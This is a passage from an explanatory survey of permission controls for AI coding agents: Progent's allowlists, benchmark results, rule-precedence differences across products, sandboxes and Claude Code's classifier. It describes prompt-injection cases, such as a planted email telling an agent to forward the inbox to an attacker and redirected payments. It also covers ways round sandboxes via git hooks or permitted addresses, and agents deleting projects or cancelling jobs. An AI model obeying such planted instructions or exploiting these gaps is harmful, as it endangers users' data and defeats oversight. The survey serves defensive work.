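Administrators can write broad rules too. In Yan's experiment, some participants set standing rules in plain language, and these blocked fewer excessive actions than asking about each action did. This may be partly because they chose "ask" for most of the rules, which sent those decisions back to the prompts. The participants were not software professionals, so a security team might do better, but few researchers seem to be working on the problem. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on securing what agents execute and found that none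 of the enforcement methods dealt with mistakes by the person who writes the policy. Such a mistake spreads further in a central list, because a broad Python rule in the company's settings exposes every developer's machine instead of just one. It is also easier to find there, since a security team can check one list more often than several hundred.

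## Allowlists written for each task

A developer who allows every Python command so that one script can run usually leaves the rule in place for later tasks. An allowlist written for a single task and dropped when the task ends prevents this carryover. Premise 2 of the classic argument, that a user needs few things and knows what they are, may also hold for a single task. Nobody can list everything an agent will need over a month of work, but one request, such as the one to comment on GitLab issue 745, may need only a few actions.

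Employers have usually granted people access by job role rather than by task, because nobody could reset an employee's permissions for every assignment. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents don't have this problem, because their tasks arrive as text and a program can work out the permissions when each task is assigned.

Someone still has to write the list. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) observes that users state a goal but rarely say which actions are off-limits. Christodorescu and colleagues add that no developer sets a policy for the request, and that the user may know nothing about security. Narrowing the list to a single task therefore restores only half of premise 2, because the agent needs few things but the user doesn't know which tool calls they are. The usual proposal is for a language model to write the list,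 but a prompt injection can mislead that model just as it can mislead the agent.

### How Progent writes and enforces a list

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, first posted April 2025 and since revised) describes a system in which a model writes the list, and ordinary code enforces it and checks every change to it.

A Progent rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, and it can set conditions on the arguments, such as an exact recipient, a maximum amount or a text pattern. The code applies forbid rules first, then allow rules, and refuses any call that matches neither, so Progent is default-deny. After a refusal, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message. Shi and colleagues mostly use the error message, which contains the reason for the refusal and an instruction to try other tools or arguments.

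Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions and drafts the list. Shi and colleagues assume that the user is honest, so at this point the model has read nothing an attacker wrote. Other systems start similarly. *DRIFT* (2025), for example, prompts a model for the minimal sequence of tool calls needed to complete the task, with a checklist of their parameters.

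The initial list is often incomplete, so Progent can update it after each tool call. A model first looks at the request and the call, but not the call's result, and decides whether an update might be needed. If so, the model reads the result and drafts a new list. The result may contain an attacker's instructions, so Progent compares the new list with the old one before using it.

A change to a list is a narrowing if the old list already allowed every call that the new one allows. Any other change is an expansion, even if it removes ten permissions and adds one. Progent compares the two lists with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. For each tool, the solver looks for a call that the new list would allow and the old list would refuse.

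Suppose the current list allows transfers below 100 dollars. A new list that allows only transfers below 50 dollars to Bob is a narrowing. A new list that allows any transfer to Bob is an expansion, because the solver can find a call that only the new list allows, such as a 500-dollar transfer to Bob. Progent applies narrowings immediately. Expansions need approval, and without it the old list stays in force.

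### The to-do email

In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from `alice@gmail.com` with the subject "TODOs for the week".

| List | What the agent has learned | What the list allows | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P*₁ | The user's request | Searching for an email with that sender and subject | First draft |
| *P*₂ | The email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account | Also reading emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages | Expansion |
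| *P*₃ | The user's Slack name is `alice` | The same, but Slack messages only to `alice` | Narrowing |
| *P*₄ | One of the 20 recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to `eve@evil.com` | The same as *P*₃ | None |
| *P*₅ | Progent has refused the agent's attempt to send that email | The same as *P*₃ | None |

The agent follows the planted instruction and tries to send the inbox to Eve, but no rule allows `send_email`, so Progent blocks the call. The agent then posts the summary to `alice` and finishes the task.

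Progent can keep `send_email` off the list at two points. The model that drafts updates may detect the injection and leave the list unchanged. If it instead proposes adding the tool, the solver labels the change an expansion, and the approver can reject it.

The approver's job is harder than it looks in the example, because the legitimate expansion also came from an email. The solver cannot distinguish it from an illegitimate one, since both would add tools because of something the agent read. The approver has to know that the user asked the agent to follow Alice's email and no other.

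In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish information that settles a choice the user has already permitted from information that would require a new permission. A trusted directory that identifies Alice as the approved recipient of a report is an example of the first kind, and a document containing an instruction to copy in Bob is an example of the second. The agent can act on the first kind if the evidence is good, but the second needs approval from someone with the authority to grant the permission. They add that a user can give this authority in advance, for example by letting a manager's task list direct the agent within a fixed set of actions. Such a rule would have allowed the Slack summary without a prompt and still refused the email to Eve.

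### What the guarantee covers

Between approvals, each list allows no more than the one before it:

*A*(*P*₀) ⊇ *A*(*P*₁) ⊇ *A*(*P*₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It holds even if an attacker completely controls the model that drafts the updates, because the solver compares only the lists, not the reasons for changing them.

The guarantee does not establish that the first list was right or that the approver judged well. An attacker can also still misuse whatever the list allows. If an agent may book any hotel in Paris, an attacker can plant a review that persuades it to book the attacker's hotel. Shi and colleagues considered such attacks out of scope and left two of them out of their tests.

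Conditions on arguments also don't limit how often the agent makes a call. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent authorised to buy one item delegates the purchase to two other agents. Each can buy one item without exceeding its own limit, so together they buy two. Preventing this requires a shared record of what the agents have already bought or reserved.

Narrowing an allowlist can't let through additional harmful calls, but it can block a call the task needs. If the model that updates the allowlist wrongly restricts messages to one colleague when the task involves two, restoring the second counts as an expansion and needs approval. If the system is set to reject all expansions, the mistake lasts until the task ends.

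### Results on AgentDojo and ASB

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks for prompt injection. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office environments. It plants instructions in the data that the agent's tools return, then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Agent Security Bench (ASB) covers ten kinds of agent and uses five attack templates. In both, the attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

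With GPT-4o running the agent, 39.9% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded without Progent. When GPT-4o also wrote lists for Progent to enforce, only 1.0% did. On ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Most of the remaining ASB failures occurred because the model allowed an attack tool whose name and description closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Rules that Shi and colleagues wrote by hand, knowing which tools to trust, reduced attack success on ASB to zero.

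In these runs, Progent approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The solver's labels therefore had no effect on what the agent could do, and the 1.0% on AgentDojo reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the lists. Shi and colleagues compared automatic approval with three other settings on AgentDojo.

| Setting | Narrowings | Expansions | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | Not made | Not made | 2.5% |
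| Reject expansions | Applied | Rejected | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Approve expansions | Applied | Applied | 1.0% |
| Human review | Applied | Reviewed, along with the first list | 0% |

Most of the benefit came from the first list, probably because many AgentDojo requests state clearly what the agent should do. Approving every expansion was still safer than never updating the list, because that setting also applies the narrowings. It also let the agent complete more tasks. The to-do task would fail under either of the first two settings, because the agent can't post to Slack without an expansion.

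The 0% for human review is a best case, because Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients and would reject a malicious address. The testers in Anthropic's approval experiment were far less careful.

A coarser method, which AgentDojo calls `tool_filter`, has a model choose the necessary tools before the agent starts and removes the rest. It let through more attacks than Progent and completed fewer tasks. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks shows why. The user asks the agent to adjust the rent according to a landlord's notice, which requires changing a scheduled payment. The attacker plants an instruction to redirect a different scheduled payment, for the user's Spotify subscription, to the attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so the filter can't block the theft without also blocking the rent adjustment.

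### Do the results hold for newer models?

The GPT-4o version in these tests dates from August 2024, and later models resist the same attacks much better. Shi and colleagues found that attacks on an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded only 6.8% of the time without Progent, and 0.5% with it. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against their undefended agent, which ran on a newer Claude model. Progent could not have improved on that, so the 39-point drop with GPT-4o is weak evidence of how much Progent would help a current agent.

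The guarantee also holds for newer models, because it doesn't depend on any model's resistance to attack. It doesn't cover whether those models write good lists, which Sharma and colleagues tested without running any attacks. They generated 3,551 possible tool calls for AgentDojo's tasks, most of them unnecessary, and checked whether each defence would allow each call. They weighted unnecessary calls by potential harm, from 1 for a needless read to 27 for an irreversible action involving money or another person.

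The table shows the results when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the lists. Its first and last rows are reference points that Sharma and colleagues built from the benchmark's own solutions. The fourth row is AC4A, a system that writes one list of permissions per task and never changes it.

| Kind of list | Unnecessary calls allowed, weighted by harm | Necessary calls allowed | Tasks with every necessary call allowed, out of 92 |
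|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tool names, any arguments | 35.5% | 100% | 92 |
| Progent, first list only | 16.1% | 88.8% | 72 |
| Progent, with updates | 10.3% | 90.2% | 70 |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 47 |
| Correct tools and exact arguments | 0.2% | 91% | 71 |

Progent allowed about as many necessary calls as the exact list, but roughly 50 times as much unnecessary access. In the rent task, it allowed the correct new amount of 1,200, but it would also have allowed the agent to set the rent to zero or one cent. Its lists permitted every call needed for 34 of the benchmark's 609 attacks, compared with 99 for the list of tool names. A model that ignores the planted text never makes those calls, but a better-crafted injection might succeed.

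With these loose allowlists, the agent completed 87.6% of the tasks, the same share as without Progent, even though some lists blocked a call that the benchmark's solution needed. Presumably the agent found another way, or its list in that run was slightly different. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the lists, completion fell to 82.5%.

AC4A reduced task completion much more, from 85.6% to 50.5%. It allowed about as much unnecessary access as Progent, with a difference within the margin of error. AC4A's lists are fixed, but that can't fully explain the drop, because Progent's first lists, without any updates, allowed far more of the necessary calls. How a system expresses its rules and what it has the model write seem to matter at least as much as whether it revises the rules.

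These measurements are limited because the benchmark's checks confirm only 27% of the labels that mark a call as necessary or unnecessary. The rest come from Sharma and colleagues' own rules. A call to a tool that the benchmark's solution never uses, for example, counts as unnecessary even if an agent could finish the task with it.

They also tested the defences on legitimate calls made at unusual points in a task, such as listing the scheduled payments before reading the landlord's notice. Progent refused 325 of the 1,432 legitimate calls, the kind of false refusal that narrowing can cause. It allowed 16 calls at one point in a task but refused them at another.

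### Lists learned from earlier runs

A harness can also derive rules from what an agent has done before. *AgentGuardian* (2026) describes a system that records an agent's runs during a trial period, groups the calls by tool and infers limits on each tool's inputs. It also builds a graph of the valid orders in which the agent made its calls, so it can refuse a call that appeared in the trial if the agent later makes it out of order.

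Such a list describes an agent's usual job, so it suits the shop's refund agent, whose next ticket will probably resemble the last hundred, better than the rainfall agent. The log also has to be long enough, since *VEPA* (2026) notes that overly permissive rules are a central concern when the log contains few examples. VEPA keeps changing its rules while the agent works. A model proposes each change, and ordinary code verifies it and replays earlier cases to check that it doesn't change decisions the old rules got right.

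One of the defences Sharma and colleagues tested, Permission Assistant, predicts whether a user would allow each call. With no history of past decisions, it allowed 8.1% of unnecessary access and 96.1% of necessary calls. When they gave it the correct decisions from other tasks, it allowed only 2.2% of unnecessary access, but also fewer necessary calls (87.7%). A real user's history would include prompts the user approved without reading, so a system that learned from it would probably be more permissive.

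When a task comes with tests, a developer can check whether it needs an allowlist entry by removing the entry and running the task again. *Aletheia* (2026) applies this idea to the rules that code repositories supply for agents, which sometimes request more access than the work requires. It withdraws a permission, has the agent attempt the task again and flags the rule if the result still passes the tests. The tests have to cover everything the developer wants, or the method will flag permissions that the task needs.

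### When the request leaves the list open

A request such as "sort out my inbox" could mean labelling emails, deleting them or replying to them. A model that tries to avoid refusals will allow all three. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent may grant too many permissions when a request is ambiguous.

Even a clear request may have more than one shortest allowlist. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) looked for the smallest set of permissions sufficient for each task it studied. On Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to a company's email, files and calendars, about 30% to 33% of tasks had more than one smallest set, and each set authorised different operations. For Google's services the figure was 3.2%.

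Choosing among the allowlists means choosing how the agent will do the task. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for preparing a report. In the first, the agent processes a few approved records on the user's own machine. In the second, it retrieves a larger dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission on its list, so the list looks minimal even though the first plan would have exposed much less data. Zhou and Zhang suggest that the agent first look for an adequate plan within the permissions it already has, and request more only if it finds none.

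They also suggest authorising the work in stages, which helps when a request is vague. The agent first gets limited access to look around, then proposes an allowlist for the rest of the task. For the inbox, it could read the subject lines and then ask to archive 400 newsletters. The user can judge that request more easily than a general permission to delete. Reading can do harm too, so the first stage needs limits on what the agent may open and where it may send what it finds.

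A list can also cover values that nobody knows yet if its rules specify where each value must come from. In *ToolFence* (2026), Zhou and Zhang describe a system that compiles permissions from the request before the agent sees any outside content, with rules that specify the permitted sources of sensitive arguments. Such a rule could limit the to-do agent to messaging the Slack name that `get_slack_info` returns. The rainfall request names ten countries and no websites, but a rule could allow the agent to fetch any site listed in an official directory of weather services. That rule would cover the archive that has moved to a university's server only if the directory was up to date.

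### Longer tasks and more approvals

Only 6% of Progent's updates on AgentDojo were expansions, and Shi and colleagues conclude that human approval would add little work for users. But AgentDojo's tasks are short. Sharma and colleagues count 339 calls in total, or between three and four per task. Even if Progent made an update after every call, the user would approve about one expansion for every five tasks.

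At the same rate, a coding task of 200 calls would need 12 approvals. Progent skips updates after calls that provide no useful information, which would lower the number. But Shi and colleagues permanently allowed harmless read-only tools in these tests, so an organisation that restricted reading would see more expansions. Longer tasks may also need more expansions per call, because an agent that has exhausted the obvious approaches starts trying unfamiliar ones.

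*AgentDyn* (2026) tested ten defences, including Progent and DRIFT, on tasks that change as the agent works. When an unplanned step came up, such as requesting a one-time password by email, agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so they finished significantly fewer tasks.

Twelve approvals are still far fewer than 200, and the user learns something new about the task from each one. "Allow Slack messages" is also easier to judge than a shell script. But an approved expansion stays in force until a later update narrows it, so one careless approval can permit many calls. Users who approve by habit would weaken Progent as they weaken ordinary prompts.

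Progent can approve some expansions automatically, such as those for tools that only read trusted local data. Zhou and Zhang propose letting one approval cover every call that carries out the same decision. They also propose that the prompt show what extra access the user is granting and whether a less intrusive alternative exists.

### Shell commands

Progent works best when each tool does one thing and has clearly labelled arguments. For example, a rule that allows `send_slack_msg` only when the recipient is `alice` describes the call's effect quite well. A shell tool's only argument is the command, so the solver can compare which commands two lists allow but not what those commands do.

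Suppose a coding agent has to fix the failing invoice test, and its list allows `python3` with any arguments. The agent can then run any script it writes without an expansion of the list. The guarantee still holds, since the set of permitted commands hasn't grown, but it provides almost no protection. If the list names each script and fixes its contents, nearly every new script needs an expansion, and the developer again has to approve code one piece at a time.

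Shi and colleagues connected Progent to OpenHands, a coding agent, but tested it on AgentDojo's office and banking tasks rather than programming work. They connected it through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its outside tools. A proxy cannot control tools built into the agent, which often include the shell. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) considers runtime policy checks untested in software repositories, where documentation often contains real commands. An agent that reads "run this script to set up the database" may legitimately need broader permissions, but an attacker can write the same instruction.

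A per-task list can avoid some of these problems by naming files instead of commands, as YoloFS's rules do. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* tested whether models can write such lists. In its benchmark, AuthBench, a model has to specify which files the agent may read, change or execute for each of 120 realistic terminal tasks. According to *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), frontier models both left out permissions that the work needed and granted others that were unused or sensitive. Telling a model to be stricter would reduce the unused or sensitive permissions, but it would probably also make the model leave out more of the needed ones.

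## Combining allow, ask and deny rules inside a sandbox

Most commercial coding agents use standing rules instead of generating a new allowlist for each task. Deny rules block a call, allow rules let it run, and ask rules send it to a person. A typical harness checks the deny rules first. Allow rules then let routine actions through, and the rest go to a person or, as in Claude Code's auto mode, to a second model. In a sample configuration from UT Austin, the agent can run `git status` freely, must ask before `git push`, and cannot use any command that starts with `sudo`, which runs a program with administrator rights.

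Ask rules make an incomplete list less of a problem, because a missing entry leads to a question instead of a refusal or a harmful action that goes through. But the rules still match text and have the weaknesses of text matching, so several vendors have added a sandbox.

### Which rule wins

Suppose the developer with the failing invoice test allows every git command with `git *` and denies pushes with `git push *`. The agent then tries `git push origin main`, which matches both rules.

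| Order of evaluation | First rule that matches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deny rules, then allow rules | `git push *` (deny) | Refuse |
| Allow rules, then deny rules | `git *` (allow) | Run |

Under the second order, the deny rule has no effect because every call it matches also matches `git *`. The settings file appears to forbid pushing, but the agent can push at any time.

GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* gives nearly the same pair of rules as an example for Copilot CLI, its terminal agent. Under those rules, Copilot CLI blocks the push. Deny rules take precedence even when the user has allowed every tool.

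If deny rules are always checked first, only calls in *A* − *D*, the allowlist minus the denylist, can run without a prompt, regardless of the order in which the developer wrote the rules. Adding a deny rule can only shrink that set. A company and a developer can therefore keep separate settings files, and an allow rule in one cannot override a deny rule in the other. The drawback is still that deny rules have no exceptions, although Anthropic permits a limited one for files. A developer can block every file whose name ends in `.env` and then exempt `sample.env` with a second pattern that begins with an exclamation mark.

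Junie CLI, a coding agent from the software company JetBrains, instead reads its rules from top to bottom and applies the first match, according to JetBrains' *Add commands to Action Allowlist*. Each rule can only allow an action or ask about it. In JetBrains' example, a rule to ask about `npm install *` stands above a rule that allows anything starting with `npm`, so Junie asks before installing a package but runs `npm test` without asking. Swapping the two lines would let Junie install packages without asking too. This order makes exceptions easy to write, but a rule added at the bottom of the file may have no effect.

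Products also differ in how they handle calls that match both an ask rule and an allow rule. Claude Code checks deny, ask and allow rules in that order, while Docker's agent checks deny, allow and ask, according to Docker's *Permissions*. If a developer allows `git *` and asks about `git push *`, Claude Code prompts before a push and Docker's agent pushes without prompting. A developer who moved from Claude Code to Docker's agent and recreated the same rules would lose the prompt without seeing an error. Docker advises narrowing the allow rule.

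Copilot CLI also has two lists, one of available tools and one of excluded tools, that control which tools it offers the model. If a user supplies both, Copilot applies the available list and ignores the excluded list, so a tool such as `web_fetch` that appears on both remains available. Permission rules have the opposite precedence, and a rule that denies a tool overrides one that allows it.

GitHub combines the two layers in an example that gives the model a shell and some file tools, and allows all git commands except `git push`. This setup is supposed to keep Copilot off the internet, but it seems to leave some access open. Although the web tools are gone, `git clone` matches the allow rule and downloads from a remote server. A user could also approve a `curl` command when Copilot asks about it.

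### Unlisted actions in five products

UT Austin's slides reduce every permission system to two questions: what the agent can touch, and when it must ask. OpenAI's Codex has a separate setting for each. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* described a sandbox mode, which determines where commands can write and whether they can use the network, and an approval policy, which determines when Codex stops to ask. In a version-controlled project, Codex's recommended combination lets it run any command within the project folder but requires it to ask before editing files elsewhere or using the network. Whether Codex asks therefore depends much more on where a command acts than on which program it runs.

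The table shows what each product does with an action that no rule matches. Most of them run simple read-only actions without asking.

| Product | Order of rules | Person present | Unattended run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.302 | Deny, ask, allow | A second model decides; in Manual mode, ask | Refuse, unless the developer selects another mode |
| Codex | Sandbox limits, then approval policy | Run inside the sandbox, ask at its edge | With the policy `never`, run inside the sandbox and block the rest |
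| Copilot CLI | Deny, allow | Ask | GitHub's guide gives no default |
| Docker's agent | Deny, allow, ask | Ask | Refuse, if the developer selects `restricted` mode |
| Junie CLI | First match from the top | Ask | JetBrains' guide gives no default |

Claude Code's default mode changed more than once in 2026. According to Anthropic, interactive sessions have started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, and only on some plans before that. Unattended runs have started in Manual mode since version 2.1.302. Before that, they could start in auto mode if, for example, the user had turned off telemetry. Two machines with identical rules could therefore have treated the same unlisted command differently.

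A developer also has to set Docker's agent to `restricted` to get refusals. Its original default is to ask, which doesn't work overnight when nobody is there to answer. A downloaded agent's author can declare a different default mode, including `autonomous`, which runs everything. That default applies only if the user hasn't set a preference, but many people who download an agent won't have set one.

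For Copilot CLI and Junie, developers would have to test what happens when nobody answers a permission prompt. Both have a setting that runs everything without asking, which avoids unanswered prompts but removes most of the protection. GitHub strongly recommends using Copilot's version only in an isolated environment.

None of these rules is meant to stop a determined attacker. Docker warns against relying on its permissions as a security boundary for untrusted agents. Cursor calls its command allowlist a "best effort system" that may be bypassed, and does not consider it a security control.

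### Refusing at the edge, running inside

A sandbox lets a developer deny access by default while allowing commands by default. The operating system blocks access to anything outside a short list of places, and the harness runs unlisted commands inside the sandbox without asking for approval.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for shell commands in Claude Code. The sandbox uses isolation features built into macOS and Linux, and its limits also apply to every program that a command starts. Commands can change files only inside the project folder. They can reach the internet only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each domain against a list and prompts the user about new ones.

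The sandbox must limit access to both files and the network. If it limited only file access, a hijacked agent could read the user's login keys and send them to an attacker. If it limited only network access, the agent could alter files outside the project to escape the sandbox and then use the network anyway.

Other vendors have chosen similar defaults. The code editor Zed stops its agent's terminal commands from writing outside the project folders or making network requests. Zed's *Sandboxing* explains that tool permissions are of limited use when an agent tries to run a complicated script. Cursor considered a very granular allowlist but built a sandbox instead, according to its *Agent Sandboxing*. In the Cursor forum thread *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled*, a user finds that sandbox mode does not apply the old allowlist. Cursor's staff reply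 that the sandbox is meant to replace it, but they agree that the settings page is confusing.

The six calls from the invoice example show the difference. Suppose the sandbox lets the agent write in the project folder and connect to the package registry (the server that supplies code libraries), and the harness asks the user to approve anything else.

| Call | Legitimate? | What the call needs | Result |
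|---|---|---|---|
| Read `src/invoice.js` | Yes | Project folder | Run |
| `npm test` | Yes | Project folder | Run |
| `npm install` (declared package) | Yes | Project folder, package registry | Run |
| `rm -rf build` | Yes | Project folder | Run |
| `git push origin main` | No | Code-hosting server | Ask |
| `curl -T debug.log` to a paste site | No | Paste site | Ask |

With both lists but no sandbox, the harness asked for approval of three of these calls, one of them legitimate, and blocked the harmless deletion. With the sandbox, it asks about only two, both harmful. This example overstates the sandbox's benefit, because both harmful calls happen to reach outside the machine.

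The result is close to the policy that did best in the earlier comparison. That policy refused actions that risked severe harm and ran the others. The sandbox sorts the actions by location, so the harness doesn't have to work out what each command does.

### Why a short list of places can stay complete

All 60 deletion programs in the earlier example must call the operating system to delete a file at a particular path, and the sandbox checks each call. One entry for the project folder therefore covers all 60 programs and any script the agent writes later.

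The list grows with the number of places the agent needs. For a coding agent, these may be a project folder, a temporary folder, a package registry and a code host. The developer usually knows them in advance, so both parts of premise 2 hold again. Premise 4, that a rule reliably identifies the thing it names, is also better supported, because the operating system checks the path a program actually opens instead of the text of a command.

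Network addresses are harder to list than folders. OpenAI's network policy for its internal use of Codex allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. This suits a team whose agents mostly contact the same few servers, but the rainfall agent would still need approval for each of the ten weather services. Codex avoids some live requests by answering web searches from OpenAI's own index of pages, but that index may not contain the data files the agent has to download.

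A domain name also identifies a machine less reliably than a path identifies a folder, because the domain's owner can change which machine the name points to. An attacker could point an approved name at a machine on the user's private network. Codex checks for this before connecting, but OpenAI acknowledges that the check only reduces the risk.

Writing to files inside the project folder can still be dangerous, because other programs run some of them automatically. Git, for example, runs scripts in `.git/hooks` when a developer saves or retrieves work, and those scripts run outside the sandbox if the developer runs Git there. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, therefore lists three mandatory controls against prompt injection: restricting network access, blocking writes outside the workspace, and blocking writes to configuration files wherever they are.

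The third control is a denylist, and like other denylists it has gaps. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which can enclose a whole Claude Code session, blocks writes to `.git/hooks` and several other sensitive paths. On macOS it checks each write when it happens, so the rule also covers repositories the agent downloads during the session, but on Linux it builds the list of blocked paths when the session starts and misses anything the agent creates later.

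Codex and Zed protect the project's entire `.git` folder, so they don't need to list the dangerous files inside it. However, git also stores commits there, so an agent cannot save a commit from inside the sandbox.

### How far a sandbox cuts prompts

Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Cursor's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland et al., February 2026) reported that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. By then, about a third of requests on supported platforms ran in Cursor's sandbox.

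The two figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic counted prompts and Cursor counted stops, and even before sandboxing, the two products required approval for different actions. Neither company describes assigning users to the sandbox at random, so sandboxed and unsandboxed sessions may have involved different work. Both companies were also promoting a new feature.

The gap between 84% and 40% matters a lot on long tasks. The earlier 200-call task with 98% coverage had four interruptions on average and about a 2% chance of none. A sandbox that removed 84% of the interruptions would lower the average to 0.64 and raise the chance of none to 53%. One that removed 40% would lower the average to 2.4 and raise the chance of none to only 9%. As before, this assumes the interruptions are independent.

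People should pay more attention when they see fewer prompts, and the prompts that remain are more often worth reading. According to Haugland, Cursor's sandboxed agents mostly ask for internet access. But a sandbox that leaves the difficult decisions to a person still relies on a fairly weak check, as Anthropic's experiment with planted commands showed.

### Harm inside the project

A sandbox that lets an agent write anywhere in a project folder does not stop it from damaging the project. It would not have helped the Cursor user whose agent deleted 90% of a project, because the files were all inside the folder. Developers rely on version control to undo such damage, but it cannot restore uncommitted work. Codex recommends read-only mode for folders without version control.

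An agent's edits can also cause damage later, outside the sandbox. For example, a hijacked agent might add a line to the project's test script that uploads the developer's login keys. The sandbox blocks the upload when the agent runs the script, but not when the developer later runs the tests in an ordinary terminal. Reading the changes first would catch the line, but Cursor warns that some setups automatically reload edited files and may run them before anyone reads them.

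The sandbox's boundary also has to be narrow enough to be useful. In another forum thread, *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*, Cursor's staff explain that the sandbox confines the agent to the workspace, and that this gives little protection if the user opens the entire disk as the workspace.

### Harm through a permitted address

The invoice developer might add the code-hosting server to the sandbox's list so that the agent can download the team's latest changes. The agent can then also push to `main`, because both operations use the same address. If the server hosts other people's projects too, a hijacked agent could upload the customer's access token to an attacker's repository there. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted network paths led Anthropic to revise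 some of its designs.

Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code has a more precise control for this case. Instead of the user's real GitHub token, the agent holds a limited credential, which it presents to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the requested operation, including whether a push is going to the configured branch, before attaching the real token. An agent that tried to push to `main` while working on another branch would fail, even though the address is permitted. But the proxy is specific to git, so developers would have to build another one for each additional service.

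Some tools run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's file tools or connected services, such as a payroll system. Anthropic therefore considers it insufficient for fully unattended runs and recommends running the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

Even that would not have stopped the agent from cancelling jobs based on a guess. The agent needed access to the cluster and was allowed to cancel jobs there, and the harm happened on the cluster, outside any sandbox on the developer's machine. Tools that act on remote systems still need their own allow, ask and deny rules.

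### What the boundary costs to maintain

Anthropic, in its March 2026 account of auto mode, calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Haugland notes that even basic build and test commands often require unexpected privileges. For example, the invoice developer may add the package registry to the allowlist and then find that one package downloads a file from somewhere else during installation.

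Agents also have to learn what the sandbox restricts. In Cursor's tests, an agent would often retry the same blocked command without asking for more access. The developers changed the tool's output to name the restriction that caused the failure and sometimes to suggest requesting permission. Agents then recovered much better and scored higher on Cursor's internal benchmark.

OpenAI reduces the conflict over network access in its cloud version of Codex by splitting the work into two phases. In the setup phase, Codex can use the network and any stored passwords to install the project's dependencies. It then removes the passwords, and the agent works offline by default. This works for the invoice repair, because the project already lists the packages it needs, but not for the rainfall agent, which doesn't find out that it needs an unusual library until it opens the data.

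Vendors can maintain part of the allowlist for users. The sandbox in Cursor 2.5 has three network settings, which allow access to the user's own list of domains, that list plus a set maintained by Cursor, or the whole internet.

A developer who tires of adding entries can still write an allow rule that is too broad. In Codex, an allow rule of `*` permits every public address except those a deny rule blocks, so the network allowlist works as a denylist. Turning on network access without the optional proxy means the deny rules don't apply either.

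In auto mode, Claude Code can avoid permanent network entries. The agent lists the addresses a command needs, and a second model reviews the command and addresses together. If the second model approves, the sandbox opens those addresses for that command only.

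## Letting a model judge the unlisted actions

A sandbox can't decide whether a push to a shared server or a request to an unfamiliar website should go ahead. Harnesses used to leave such decisions to a person, but Anthropic and OpenAI now offer an action classifier, a second model that approves or blocks proposed tool calls.

Anthropic released its version, Claude Code's auto mode, as a research preview in March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* then still recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August it became the starting mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and interactive sessions on every plan now start in it, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against version 2.1.322 in November, gives the same default, except that the HIPAA configuration starts in Manual mode. On 22 October Anthropic announced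 that most other Claude apps would get the same default the following week on Pro, Max and Team plans.

### Which actions reach the classifier

Claude Code puts each action through three checks, and the first one that applies settles the matter:

1. The user's deny, ask and allow rules.
2. A built-in exemption for actions that only read, and for edits to files in the working directory. Edits to a few protected paths are not exempt.
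3. The classifier, which judges everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to connected services.

A command that matches an allow rule never reaches the classifier, so a broad allow rule would exempt many commands from its review. Auto mode suspends the broad rules it recognises, using the list that Anthropic concedes will be incomplete. Anthropic also warns that even a narrow rule can let through a destructive option that its author did not anticipate. The `classifyAllShell` setting suspends every shell allow rule in auto mode, which adds a short delay to each command.

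Anthropic exempts edits inside the project from the classifier's review because developers can check them in version control. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the risk was not. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of the agent's 253 state-changing actions (36.8%) were file edits that skipped the classifier, so every unsafe edit among them went through. The prompts concerned servers and deployments, where a file in the project may control a live system. The exemption probably does less harm in ordinary programming.

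### What the classifier reads

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model is instructed to err on the side of blocking and outputs only yes or no. If it flags the action, it processes the same material again and reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

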